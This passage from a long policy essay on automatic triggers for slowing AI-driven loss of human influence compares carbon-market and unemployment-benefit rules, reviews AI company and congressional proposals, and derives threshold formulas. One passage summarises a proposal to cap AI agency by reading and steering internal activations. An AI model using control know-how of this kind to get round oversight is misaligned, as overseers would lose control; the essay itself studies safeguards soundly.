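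Official registries record every allowance, so regulators can calculate the surplus without estimating a long-term trend, unlike the output gap or the credit gap. Firms can also predict how the reserve will respond. A credible rule can therefore have effects before it applies. The price of an allowance rose from about €5 in mid-2017 to about €25 in mid-2019, and much of the increase came before the first withdrawal. Lawmakers had doubled the withdrawal rate from 12% to 24% in 2018, and traders probably bought allowances because they expected scarcity.

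Firms' expectations can also undermine such a rule. If a government announces that it will close its coal plants in ten years, firms expect allowances to be cheap later, so they save fewer and emit more now. The surplus of allowances shrinks, the reserve withdraws fewer of them, and total emissions may rise. Similarly, firms that expect a limit on AI could rush to integrate it beforehand.

Lawmakers have both strengthened the reserve and come under pressure to weaken it. Since 2023 the EU has cancelled allowances in the reserve above a set level, now 400 million. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits* puts the total cancelled by the end of 2024 at 3.2 billion, about three years of the emissions the market covers. In 2022, during the energy crisis, the Commission proposed selling allowances from the reserve to raise €20 billion,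 but lawmakers found the money elsewhere. In 2026 it proposed ending the cancellations. The formula for withdrawals has still operated every year since 2019.

### Germany's Climate Act

Germany's Climate Act of 2019 set yearly emission limits for sectors such as transport, buildings and industry. If a sector exceeded its limit, the excess reduced its limits for the remaining years to 2030. The ministry in charge also had to propose an immediate programme to bring the sector back within its limits.

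The timetable was fast. The Federal Environment Agency published the previous year's emissions by 15 March, and an independent Council of Experts checked them within a month. The ministry then had three months, so its programme was due by mid-July. Here are the first published figures for the two sectors that exceeded their limits most often, in millions of tonnes of CO2 equivalent:

| Year | Transport: emitted (limit) | Buildings: emitted (limit) |
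|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 146 (150) | 120 (118) |
| 2021 | 148 (145) | 115 (113) |
| 2022 | 148 (139) | 112 (107) |
| 2023 | 146 (133) | 102 (101) |

In 2021 the ministries responsible for buildings proposed more subsidies for renovation, but the Council of Experts could not confirm that these would cut emissions by as much as the ministries claimed. The first programme for transport, in July 2022, was much weaker. The transport ministry argued that it only had to make up for the three million tonnes of excess emissions in 2021, but the Council read the Act as also requiring compliance in the following years. The ministry estimated that its measures would save about 14 million tonnes by 2030, against an expected shortfall of around 260 million. The Council found the programme so inadequate that it declined to examine it in detail.

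Transport exceeded its limit again in 2022. By then the coalition had agreed to change the Act, and the transport ministry pointed to the government's general climate plan instead of presenting the new programme that the law required. Environmental groups sued, and in November 2023 a Berlin court ordered the government to adopt immediate programmes for transport and buildings. The government appealed, which delayed enforcement.

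In April 2024 the transport minister, Volker Wissing, warned that he might have to ban driving at weekends if parliament did not amend the Act before the next programme was due in July. Critics replied that a speed limit and other milder measures were available. Parliament passed the amendment two weeks after his warning, and it took effect two days after the deadline.

The amendment kept the sector figures for monitoring but removed each ministry's duty to respond when its sector exceeds them. The government as a whole must now act if projections show, two years in a row, that Germany's total emissions from 2021 to 2030 will exceed the combined limit. The Council of Experts expected emissions to exceed the limit in its 2024 assessment but to stay just within it in its 2025 assessment, so the government did not have to act.

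There is a reasonable case for the change, because a tonne of CO2 does the same harm whether it comes from a car or a power station, and a country can save money by cutting emissions where it is cheapest. Projections can also reveal a problem before it shows in past emissions. But the change lets a slow sector rely on cuts in the others, so fast cuts in electricity may hide a lack of progress in transport until little time is left to replace the cars. Requiring two bad projections also delays the response by a year.

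### Which rules survived

The Swiss levy and the EU reserve both remained in force after being triggered repeatedly, while the German rule lasted less than five years. Speed of response does not explain the difference. German ministries had to respond within about six and a half months of the end of the year, whereas the EU reserve starts withdrawals after eight months and the Swiss levy rose after twelve.

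A better explanation is how much the rules left officials to decide. The Swiss and European rules specify the response itself, a tax rate or a number of allowances, so officials only have to calculate it. The German Act required a minister to devise unpopular measures after the sector had missed its limit, and the minister could delay, offer too little or campaign against the law. A brake on AI would have the same weakness if it required a ministry to "submit a plan" once the indicator crossed a threshold.

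The comparison with the Swiss levy isn't entirely fair, because that levy doesn't cover motor fuels and the German rule failed mainly over transport. If the Swiss had applied automatic increases to petrol, voters might have repealed them too. A rule can also survive and still be too weak. Mail & Guardian reports that a UNEP review of more than 220 policy evaluations associates carbon taxes and emissions trading with emissions 5% to 13% lower than without such a policy.

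### Whether human influence could have a budget

A carbon budget works because a tonne of CO2 causes about the same warming no matter who emits it or when. The obvious counterpart for AI is the total amount of work people have handed over to it. In the bistable model of Park and colleagues, a budget for this total would work perfectly if people never relearned anything, because capability would shrink to exp(−β × total delegation) of its starting value, where β is the forgetting rate. Delegating a tenth of all tasks for 230 time units would then halve capability, as would delegating all tasks for 23.

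Once learning is included, people who start with full skill and delegate everything for 23 units of time still lose half their skill, but those who delegate a tenth of their work for 230 units keep about 93%. The same total amount of delegation can therefore do serious damage or very little, depending on how fast people delegate. The kind of work also matters, since an hour of AI spell-checking is not equivalent to an hour of AI decisions on asylum claims. The computing power used for AI is easier to measure but has the same problem, and the amount needed for a given task keeps falling.

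A budget makes more sense for things that recover slowly or not at all, such as the number of people who can do a job without AI. Suppose a tax office has 1,000 caseworkers who can decide cases unaided. If it had to withdraw its AI system, it would need 300 of them to run a basic service and train replacements, so its budget is a loss of 700. If 100 leave each year and none are replaced, the budget lasts seven years. With the 57-month total lag from the earlier example, another 475 would leave before a brake took effect, so the brake must trigger while at least 775 remain, a little over two years after the losses begin.

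The office could count these people each year by having them work without AI. The figure of 300 would be a guess until the office had tried to run without the system, and it would differ between institutions. A skills budget also cannot show whether anyone still has the authority to switch the system off. A legislature could separately count the kinds of decision that the law reserves for people, and count each transfer to AI against a fixed limit.

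Setting a budget for a state's dependence on its citizens is harder than setting one for emissions. The share of public revenue that comes from taxes on work is measurable, and its decline would bear directly on the rentier-state argument. But this share is a current level that a change in tax law can raise or lower, and nobody has established how far it can fall before a government stops responding to its citizens.

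## Unemployment triggers, in force and proposed for AI

Most proposals for an automatic response to AI use the unemployment rate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes it about a week after each month ends and revises it very little, so it is available much sooner than reliable figures for labour's share of income. American law has also tied benefits to unemployment since 1970, so there is half a century of experience with triggers of this kind.

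### Extended Benefits

Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Under the Extended Benefits programme, a state adds up to 13 more weeks when its unemployment is high enough. The basic test uses the insured unemployment rate, the share of insured workers who are claiming regular benefits. This rate must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be at least 20% above its average for the same weeks of the previous two years.

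States can also adopt a test based on the total unemployment rate, which counts everyone who is out of work and looking for a job. The three-month average must be at least 6.5% and at least 10% above its level in the same months of either of the previous two years. If the average reaches 8% and meets the same 10% condition, the extension is 20 weeks.

The basic test fires late because many unemployed people never claim benefits. Common Dreams' *AI Is Changing Work*, an opinion article, says that only about one in four receives them, and fewer than 13% in some states. If a quarter of the unemployed claim, the insured rate reaches 5% only when total unemployment is about 18%. The share who claim does rise in a recession, because more of the unemployed have been laid off and so qualify. Even so, the national insured rate peaked at about 5% in 2009, when total unemployment was above 9%. Graduates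 who have never had a job usually can't claim at all, so a fall in hiring of young people would hardly raise the insured rate.

The programme switches off early because its trigger compares unemployment with earlier years. Suppose unemployment in a state jumps from 5% to 9% and stays there. For two years the rate is well above at least one of the earlier figures. After that, both comparison years are also at 9%, and the extra weeks of benefits end even though unemployment has not fallen. In December 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two, but Extended Benefits still ended in one state after another during 2012, when national unemployment was around 8%. The British credit trend had the same flaw, since a long boom made high debt look normal.

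Money was another obstacle. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Unemployment Insurance Holding the Line*, the federal government typically covers at least half the cost of extended benefits, which can leave states to pay the rest. Only about a dozen states had adopted the total unemployment test before 2009. After Congress offered to pay the whole cost in February 2009, more than two dozen others adopted it, mostly for only as long as the offer lasted.

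Congress has therefore had to pass temporary extensions seven times since it created the programme: in 1971, 1974, 1982, 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020. The 1991 extension came eight months after the recession had ended, and the 2002 extension four months after. In 2020 Congress acted within weeks. Temporary extensions can also lapse, as one did for about seven weeks in 2010 while Congress argued over renewing it.

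Lawmakers have long known about these faults. KTVZ's *Wyden, colleagues introduce bill to overhaul unemployment insurance* (2023) quotes Michele Evermore of the Century Foundation saying that bipartisan commissions recommended reforms in 1980 and 1996. But in 1981, just as a severe recession was beginning, Congress raised the basic threshold from 4% to 5% and abolished a national trigger. The *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* would make the federal government pay the full cost of the extra weeks and start them when unemployment rises by half a point. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2025, and it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee, according to the congressional record of the bill (2025).

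Like the Swiss levy, the programme has a formula, but Congress set the thresholds so high that lawmakers still had to make most of the important decisions.

### The Sahm rule

The half-point test in the 2025 bill comes from Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist. In 2019 she proposed that the government automatically send people money, totaling about 0.7% of GDP, at the start of a recession. She needed a signal that was quick and hard to dispute. Her rule compares the three-month average of the unemployment rate with the lowest such average of the previous 12 months. When the difference reaches 0.5 percentage points, a recession has probably begun.

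The rule detects recessions only after they start. In the data Sahm used, it identified every American recession since 1970, usually within a few months of its start, with no false alarms. That is early enough for a payment that takes weeks to arrive, and much earlier than Congress usually acted.

In July 2024 the unemployment rate rose to 4.3%. The three-month average was 4.13%, against a low of 3.6%, so the difference was 0.53 percentage points and the rule signalled a recession. No recession followed. The economy grew by nearly 3% that year, and the difference fell back below the threshold in October. Sahm had doubted that a recession was under way. Immigration had increased the number of people looking for work, so unemployment rose even though employers were laying off few people. If her payments had been law, the government would have paid out about $200 billion while the economy was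 growing and inflation was still close to 3%.

The rule also cannot detect a slow rise. If unemployment goes up by 0.04 points every month, the three-month average is 0.48 points above its low after a year. The gap then stays at 0.48, because the oldest month keeps dropping out of the comparison and the low rises as fast as the average. Unemployment could rise from 4% to 8.8% in ten years without triggering the rule. The rule misses any increase slower than half a point a year, however long it lasts, and gradual disempowerment could easily be that slow. A fixed threshold would eventually detect such a rise, though it might do so late.

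### Anthropic's three tiers

The most detailed proposal from an AI company is the Economic Policy Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. It has three tiers and uses the unemployment rate as its primary trigger because people understand it and governments measure it regularly.

At about 5% unemployment (Tier 1), the government would prepare. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for all Americans, which could hold shares in AI companies, along with insurance against lower pay after a job loss and tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy their workers. At about 10% (Tier 2), the government would extend unemployment insurance through a reformed, uniform trigger and pay for basic needs after benefits run out. If unemployment exceeded historical peaks (Tier 3), it would replace incomes for a large part of the workforce over a long period, and might need new taxes on capital,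 consumption or AI use.

The framework's only brake applies at Tier 2 levels, if disruption exceeds what the economy can absorb. Anthropic would then support regulations and incentives for firms "that manage the pace of displacement". It insists that they apply to all firms, since one that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors. The commitment is notable from a company that sells the technology, but Anthropic does not specify the rules. A legislature that waited for 10% unemployment before drafting them would be doing so after the brake was already needed, much as German ministries had to devise a climate programme after exceeding their limits.

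The level is also very high. Unemployment has reached 10% in only three episodes since the Second World War, in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. "Historical peaks" could mean the 14.8% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933.

Besides unemployment, Anthropic wants governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income, because people may keep their jobs while pay and security get worse. These other measures have no thresholds, so nothing would happen automatically if wages collapsed while unemployment stayed at 5%. A small government unit would track AI's effects and flag early signs that call for a response, which makes the arrangement closer to guided discretion than to an automatic rule.

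The framework is more persuasive on preparation. Anthropic argues that the investment accounts have to start before disruption is visible, because they need years to grow. It also notes that many states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which took months to implement emergency extensions during the pandemic. An automatic trigger would remove the delay in deciding to extend benefits, but it would not make these systems any faster.

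Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for workers, and says that help suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting fall worse by tying income more closely to employment. When a trigger fires, nobody may know which has started. A trigger modelled on Extended Benefits would work particularly badly in a lasting fall, because it switches off once high unemployment has become normal.

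### Bills in Congress and other proposals

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research institute GovAI, found six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026. They concentrated on collecting data and training workers. GovAI recommended policies that lawmakers could scale up as AI's effects grew, and several later proposals are designed to be scaled up in this way.

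The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which Representative Greg Casar introduced on 6 August 2026, would tax large AI models and spend the money on public jobs. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, a company would initially pay either 2% of the market value of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is higher. Both rates would rise by formula once unemployment passes 5%.

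The bill uses a measure called U-4, which counts the unemployed plus people who have stopped looking because they believe there is no work for them. It would therefore include some of the people whose departure from the American workforce in 2013 made the Federal Reserve's threshold misleading, but not those who retire early or go back to college. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Mass unemployment might well count as one, so officials could suspend the tax just when the rate was highest.

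In The American Prospect, Casar writes that the tax should "slow down job loss" and pay for a jobs programme. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) adds that it would help cancel the tax advantage firms get from automating a job. At the starting rates, the tax would barely slow automation. If the price of using AI halves every year, a 3% tax delays automation by about 16 days, and a one-year delay would require a 100% tax.

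The compensation would also be small at first. If the taxed companies earn $200 billion a year from AI services and a public job with health insurance costs $80,000 a year, a 3% tax would pay for 75,000 jobs. One percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and employing them all would take 68% of the companies' revenue. The starting tax rate therefore matters far less than how steeply the rate rises with unemployment.

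The computer scientist Serena Booth, whom Casar's office quotes in support, argues that the tax will raise little revenue if predictions of mass job losses are wrong, so a false alarm would cost little. But AI companies could earn a great deal by helping people work better, and they would still owe the basic 2% or 3%. An unnecessary tax would have a modest cost because the rate is low, and a rate high enough to slow AI would cost more.

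Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced in October 2026, would extend unemployment benefits and leave AI companies alone. People could claim for 52 weeks, double the usual maximum, once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. A draft from Senator Brian Schatz has a lower threshold. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that it would set off "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters in a row.

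Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, proposed an AI Dividend in April 2026 while running for Congress. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, he wanted to tax AI use and equity in the leading AI firms and pay the proceeds directly to people as compensation for lost work. He lost the Democratic primary in June, 39% to 35%.

OpenAI also supports automatic triggers, which it proposed in an April 2026 paper on industrial policy. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises the proposal as cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds". The summary gives no figures for these thresholds. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomes the idea but objects to aid for particular industries, which it compares with Trade Adjustment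 Assistance, a programme for workers who lost jobs to imports. That programme's narrow eligibility rules kept many people out.

None of these bills is law. Casar's bill went to two House committees and had gained one more cosponsor by 20 August. Its sponsors are all Democrats, as are Wyden and Schatz, and Republicans controlled both chambers when the Democrats made these proposals. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

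### How soon each trigger would fire

*Getting to all-of-the-above* (Brookings, 2026) sorts policies for AI and work into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Most of the triggers above would start a buffer. The last column of the table assumes that unemployment is steady at 4.5% and then rises by one percentage point a year in every state.

| Design | Indicator and threshold | Response | Slows AI or compensates? | Months until it fires |
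|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | U-4 above 5% | Higher tax on AI, more public jobs | Compensates, slows AI slightly | 6 |
| Sahm rule (2019 proposal) | Unemployment 0.5 points above its low | Payments to individuals | Compensates | 7 |
| Schatz draft | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | "Whole of government response" | Depends on the measures chosen | 18 |
| Extended Benefits (in force, optional test) | Unemployment at least 6.5% and rising | 13 more weeks of benefits | Compensates | 25 |
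| Wyden's bill | Unemployment of 8.5% | Benefits for up to 52 weeks | Compensates | 48 |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Unemployment of about 10% | Longer benefits, rules on the pace of displacement | Both | 66 |
| Anthropic, Tier 3 | Unemployment above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes | Compensates | 124 (if the peak is 14.8%) |
| OpenAI | Disruption from AI, no figure in its summary | Cash, training, wage insurance | Compensates | Unknown |
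| AI Dividend | Lost work, no figure in Transformer's account | Payments from taxes on AI | Mainly compensates | Unknown |

The only design with an explicit brake on displacement takes five and a half years to trigger. In the hypothetical example where erosion becomes irreversible after six years, that would leave six months to write the rules, pass them and make them work. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that unemployment starts to rise as soon as influence detectably falls.

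The order would matter less in a fast crisis. If unemployment rose by one point a month, Tier 2 would begin after about half a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of unemployment of 10% to 20% within one to five years, and high thresholds make more sense for a company that expects unemployment near that level. CBS News notes that such losses have not happened.

### Low unemployment with less influence

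A trigger tied to unemployment protects human influence only if the two move together, and there are several ways for influence to fall first.

People who lose work may stop looking for it. If 59 of 100 adults have jobs and three are looking for one, the unemployment rate is 3/62, or 4.8%. If six of those with jobs then lose them and leave the workforce to study, retire early or care for relatives, employment falls by a tenth, but the unemployment rate rises only to 3/56, or 5.4%. Even Schatz's low threshold would not be met. Labour force participation would show the change, which is a good reason to give that secondary signal its own threshold.

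People may also keep working for much less money. Anthropic cites economists' scenarios in which output doubles while wages collapse. If total wages halved and output doubled, labour's share of output would fall from 60% to 15% without anyone losing a job. Workers would then have far less influence as customers and taxpayers.

People can also lose influence while keeping their jobs. A caseworker, judge, editor or minister who approves whatever an AI system recommends still counts as employed. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI's Impact on US Workforce*, Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organisation in Indianapolis, told senators that the greatest long-term risk is disruption of the career paths on which people gain experience, rather than widespread unemployment. The fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fits that concern.

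A successful jobs programme could also hide the displacement. Suppose AI displaces 3% of the workforce, unemployment rises from 5% to 8%, and Casar's programme hires everyone affected. Unemployment returns to 5%, and the tax falls back to its starting rate, which is too low to pay for the jobs. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting the people in publicly funded jobs as unemployed when they set the rate. Those people would have an income and useful work, but private employers would still need fewer workers than before.

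Unemployment also often rises for reasons unrelated to AI. All three post-war episodes of 10% unemployment would have set off Tier 2. Income support would have been the right response each time, because people who lose their jobs need money whatever the cause, but slowing AI would have been the wrong one. A trigger for slowing AI therefore also needs evidence that AI caused the job losses.

That evidence is hard to get. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill, still awaiting the governor's signature in July, that would make employers report each March how many workers AI had displaced and how many posts they had left unfilled because of it. A job lost in January could therefore take 14 months to appear in a report. The National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) notes that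 an earlier version also taxed firms that replaced workers with AI. The sponsor, Michelle Hinchey, dropped the tax because she could not say clearly where the money would go. If a later law taxed firms according to these reports, they would have a reason to attribute layoffs to other causes.

The difficulty of attributing job losses to AI is also an argument against a separate unemployment scheme for workers displaced by AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends higher, longer and more widely available benefits for everyone who loses a job, and warns that an AI-only scheme would face problems with eligibility and with getting Congress to renew it.

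### Whether income support shifts the dependence

Even a well-timed benefit might not preserve people's influence, because it could shift the burden in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, leaving people dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

A government's budget shows the change most clearly. Suppose a state raises 80% of its revenue from wages and what workers buy, and 20% from profits. A strike that halved work for a year would cost it 40% of its revenue. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the state raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, which it uses to pay everyone an income, and only 20% from wages and what workers buy. The same strike would cost it 10%. A single AI company that paid half of the AI taxes could cost the state 40% by moving abroad. Household incomes might be higher than before, but the power to put pressure on the government would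 have passed from workers to that company.

Elections would remain, but voters could no longer back their votes with economic pressure. A benefit could also make people less likely to demand a brake by relieving their hardship.

The reply is that people with a secure income are harder to pressure. They can refuse a bad job, stay on strike for longer, or criticise an employer without risking their rent. They also have time for politics, and receiving an income from the state need not make them passive. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that Social Security pensions helped make older Americans one of the country's most active groups of voters, who then defended the pensions against cuts.

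Income support strengthens workers' bargaining power while AI is expensive, but can speed up their replacement once it is cheap. Suppose a worker can live on benefits of 30 a day and an AI system could do the same job for 80. Any wage between the two suits both worker and employer, and splitting the difference gives 55. Raising the benefit to 50 raises the wage to 65. If the cost of the AI then falls to 40, a benefit of 30 would give a wage of 35, but with a benefit of 50 no wage suits both sides and the employer uses the AI.

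After that, people can protect the benefit only through politics. Alaska is a mild test of this. For decades oil paid for most of the state's budget, and Alaskans have paid no state income tax since 1980. Since 1982 the state has sent each resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend is popular and has survived more than forty years, which supports the reply to Kulveit and colleagues. But when oil revenue fell, the governor cut the 2016 payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, the state's supreme court upheld the cut, and later payments have mostly stayed below the old formula. Alaskans also had jobs, a federal government and 49 other states to move to, and a country that depended on AI revenue could not count on any of these.

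Ownership might be harder to take away than a benefit that a legislature votes on each year. Anthropic's investment accounts could give people shares in AI companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies. Neither proposal requires unemployment to rise first. Shareholders have a legal claim, and possibly votes on how a company behaves, but they still need courts and a government willing to enforce the claim. They would therefore be safest if they acquired the shares while the state still depended on them as workers and taxpayers.

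## Setting a threshold and designing the brake

Unemployment of 5% or 10% is a convenient round number for a trigger, but it has no connection with how long a response takes. A legislature that wants to stop a decline in time has to work backwards from the level it must not reach:

threshold = level of no return + rate of decline × total lag + measurement error

Suppose an index of human influence stands at 100 today and falls by 4 points a year, and the loss becomes irreversible at 60. The total lag is four years, so the index falls 16 points during it. The published figure can also be up to 5 points too high. The brake should therefore trigger when the published figure reaches 60 + 16 + 5 = 81.

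The formula assumes that the brake stops the decline completely. If it only halves the rate, an index that has fallen from 81 to 65 during the lag still reaches 60 after another two and a half years.

It also assumes a steady decline. If the rate instead starts at 4 points a year and doubles every two years, the index loses 4 × (2/ln 2) × (2^(L/2) − 1) points over a lag of L years, or about 35 points over four years. The threshold then rises to almost 100, so the brake would have to be triggered almost as soon as the decline begins. If a government kept the threshold at 81, the index would be falling by almost 11 points a year when it reached that level. It would pass 60 about 18 months later, two and a half years before the brake took effect.

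| Total lag | Threshold if the decline is steady | Threshold if the rate doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 81 | 100 |
| 3 years | 77 | 86 |
| 2 years | 73 | 77 |
| 1 year | 69 | 70 |

If the decline is accelerating, cutting the lag from four years to three lowers the threshold by about 14 points, while a perfectly accurate index would lower it by only 5. Drafting the rules and hiring inspectors in advance may therefore gain more time than improving the statistics.

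### An unknown level of no return

Nobody knows the true level of no return, which the example sets at 60. Suppose experts think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 80. A threshold of 81, based on the middle of that range, would have a 50% chance of being too low. A threshold of 91 would be high enough for three quarters of the range, and 97 for nine tenths. Covering the whole range would require a threshold of 101, which means the brake is already due.

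Trials could replace some of the guesswork. A few tax offices could go much further with AI than the rest of the country, then try to work without it for a month. If they managed at an index value of 70, the trial would have demonstrated recovery from that level, and adding 16 and 5 would give a threshold of 91. If they failed, the damage would be limited to those offices. But like the small-scale experiments Gans recommends, these trials would reveal little about the political effects.

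The threshold also depends on how much worse a missed alarm is than a false one. Suppose harmless dips take the index to about 95, while dangerous declines have taken it to about 85 by the time the brake is due. Published figures scatter around both values with a standard deviation of 5. If p is the probability that a decline is dangerous, M the cost of a missed alarm and F the cost of a false one, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

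90 + 2.5 × ln[pM / ((1 − p)F)]

The 90 is halfway between the two values, and 2.5 is the variance of the scatter (25) divided by the 10 points between them. With p at 10%, the results are:

| Cost of a missed alarm relative to a false one | Threshold | Dangerous declines missed | Harmless dips that trigger the brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 90 | 15% | 17% |
| 100 times | 96 | 1% | 58% |
| 1,000 times | 102 | Under 0.1% | 91% |

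Each tenfold increase in how bad a missed alarm is judged to be, relative to a false one, raises the threshold by about 6 points. Halving the scatter in the index would reduce that to 1.4 points, so people who disagree about how bad the loss would be could still settle on similar thresholds. With these figures, someone who thinks a missed alarm is a thousand times worse than a false one should keep the brake on almost permanently. That is reasonable only if the brake does little harm, so the choices of brake and threshold depend on each other.

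### Level, rate of change or forecast

A fixed threshold is easy to understand and hard to dispute, but the right level depends on how fast the indicator is falling. In the first example, the threshold would be 73 if the indicator fell 2 points a year and 97 if it fell 8.

A trigger based on the rate of change reacts sooner when a decline speeds up. However, if each annual figure has a typical error of 5 points, the difference between two of them has a typical error of about 7, so a measured fall of 4 points could easily be a fall of 11 or a rise of 3. Averaging the change over five years reduces the error to 1.4 points a year, but understates the current rate of an accelerating decline. A rate trigger also never fires if the decline stays slow, which was the weakness of the Sahm rule.

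A forecast uses both the index's level and its rate of decline. The brake applies if the index, minus the expected loss during the lag, is below 65. With a four-year lag, an index of 90 falling by 8 points a year gives 90 − 32 = 58, so the brake applies. An index of 75 falling by 2 points a year gives 75 − 8 = 67, so it doesn't yet.

Triggering the brake on a forecast is the best option in principle, but it gives whoever makes the forecast a lot of power. Germany's amended Climate Act, for example, makes the duty to act depend on projections. Legislators could reduce this power by writing the extrapolation formula into the law. They could also add a fixed level as a backstop, so that either condition would trigger the brake.

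### One indicator or several

A single indicator makes it clear when the brake should engage, but it can miss a loss of human influence in areas it doesn't measure. Several indicators need a rule for combining them. Suppose three indicators each detect 70% of dangerous declines and give a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous declines caught | False alarms |
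|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any of the three | 97% | 27% |
| At least two of the three | 78% | 3% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three indicators to cross the threshold does better on both counts than relying on one. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a recession or a change in reporting rules could distort all three at once. Averaging the indicators is riskier because it can hide a large fall in one of them. If political influence fell from 100 to 50 while economic and cultural influence stayed at 100, the average would be 83, still above a threshold of 81.

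Requiring indicators to agree also delays the response if they move one after another. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking how changes in one system affect the others, for example by monitoring AI's role in lobbying. A mild response could follow when any one indicator crosses its threshold, and a more disruptive one when two do.

### Steps, release levels and standing margins

A graduated response starts with mild steps, which reduce the harm done by false alarms. These steps also test the system by showing which firms have to comply and how long compliance takes. But each step gives firms another chance to lobby, and some brakes can't be applied in stages.

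If only the strongest measure would stop the decline, then in the first example that measure should trigger at 81 and the milder ones earlier, perhaps at 96 and 90. The tiers proposed for unemployment hold back the strongest measures until the damage is severe. That suits income support, which people need once they have lost their incomes, but a brake has to reach full strength while people still have most of their influence.

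The index level for lifting the brake should be higher than the level for applying it. If both were 81, measurement error alone could switch the brake on and off from year to year, and firms would keep dismissing and rehiring people. A release level of 91, which exceeds the threshold by twice the measurement error, would prevent most of this. Hysteresis is another reason for a gap, because restoring human influence can require cutting AI use further than preventing its loss would have. However, after a false alarm or a lasting but harmless change, the index might never return to 91, so the law could also lift the brake for any institution that shows in a drill that it can work without AI.

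A standing margin is protection required before any signal appears, much as bank regulators now set a positive neutral rate for their capital buffer so that banks hold it even in normal times. If staff work without AI one day in ten, the office gives up about a tenth of the time AI saves. But if the decline might accelerate, the calculated threshold is close to 100, so waiting for a signal gains little. The margin would also have to be large, since doing a fifth of tasks without AI did not keep skill from collapsing in Park and colleagues' model.

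### Which brake to use

Kulveit and colleagues list several possible brakes: mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular fields, restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Nobody has compared them in use, so the speeds below are judgements.

| Brake | Speed | Reversibility | Main weakness |
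|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use | Months to collect, longer to change behaviour | Easy to lift, unless the budget depends on it | Falling AI prices cancel it out |
| Required human decisions | Weeks if the staff are still there, years if not | Easy to lift, hard to restore once skills are gone | People may simply approve what AI suggests |
| Limits on AI ownership | Immediate if it comes before AI systems hold assets | Lifting it is hard to undo | People can act as nominal owners |
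| Limits on AI autonomy | Potentially quick, since it is a software setting | Easy in both directions | Nobody has shown reliable control |

A tax lets each firm keep its most valuable uses of AI. But if the cost of using AI halves every year, a tax that holds the price steady has to reach 300% after two years and 1,500% after four. The tax also gives the government a financial interest in more AI use. Kulveit and colleagues suggest spending some of the revenue on subsidies for human participation in key sectors, which would reduce that interest and help people compete with AI.

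Required human decisions protect influence more directly and keep people in practice, but they only work with enough staff. Suppose an office handles 500,000 cases a year and a proper decision takes two hours. It needs 625 caseworkers, each working 1,600 hours a year. If only 300 remain, they have less than an hour per case, so they would mostly sign decisions without properly considering them. Applying the rule could take years once the office has shed its staff, compared with weeks today.

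A law that bars AI systems from owning companies or voting shares disrupts little while they own almost nothing. Once they hold assets, creditors, customers and business partners depend on those holdings, and taking them back becomes expensive. Because allowing ownership is harder to reverse than banning it, a standing ban is more suitable than one that takes effect only when an indicator crosses a threshold.

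Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose an adjustable limit on an AI system's agency, which they define by how rigidly it holds preferences, how far it operates without human oversight and how persistently it pursues goals. They would train simple statistical probes to read these properties from the system's internal activity, then shift that activity until each property reached a target value. Regulators could set lower limits for sensitive fields and an absolute ceiling for all systems, and insurers could charge more for systems with higher agency.

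Such a control could be adjusted in small steps within hours. But the paper reports no experiments and says the approach needs testing across fields and types of system. More frequent requests for approval protect human influence only if the people asked can judge them. For now, requiring human decisions looks like the better brake for public institutions, provided the requirement begins while the staff are still there.

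### Why governments lift their own brakes

A government may sincerely plan to apply a brake and still have good reason not to when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) called this the inconsistency of optimal plans, now usually known as time inconsistency. In the paper's example, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. But people know that once houses are there, the government will find it worthwhile to build dams and levees, so they build on the plain and the government then protects them.

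The government isn't short-sighted or mistaken in this example. The problem is that its later decision affects what people do earlier. Let x be what people do now and p the policy that the government will choose later. The full effect of p on welfare is

direct effect of p + (change in x from expecting p) × (effect of x on welfare)

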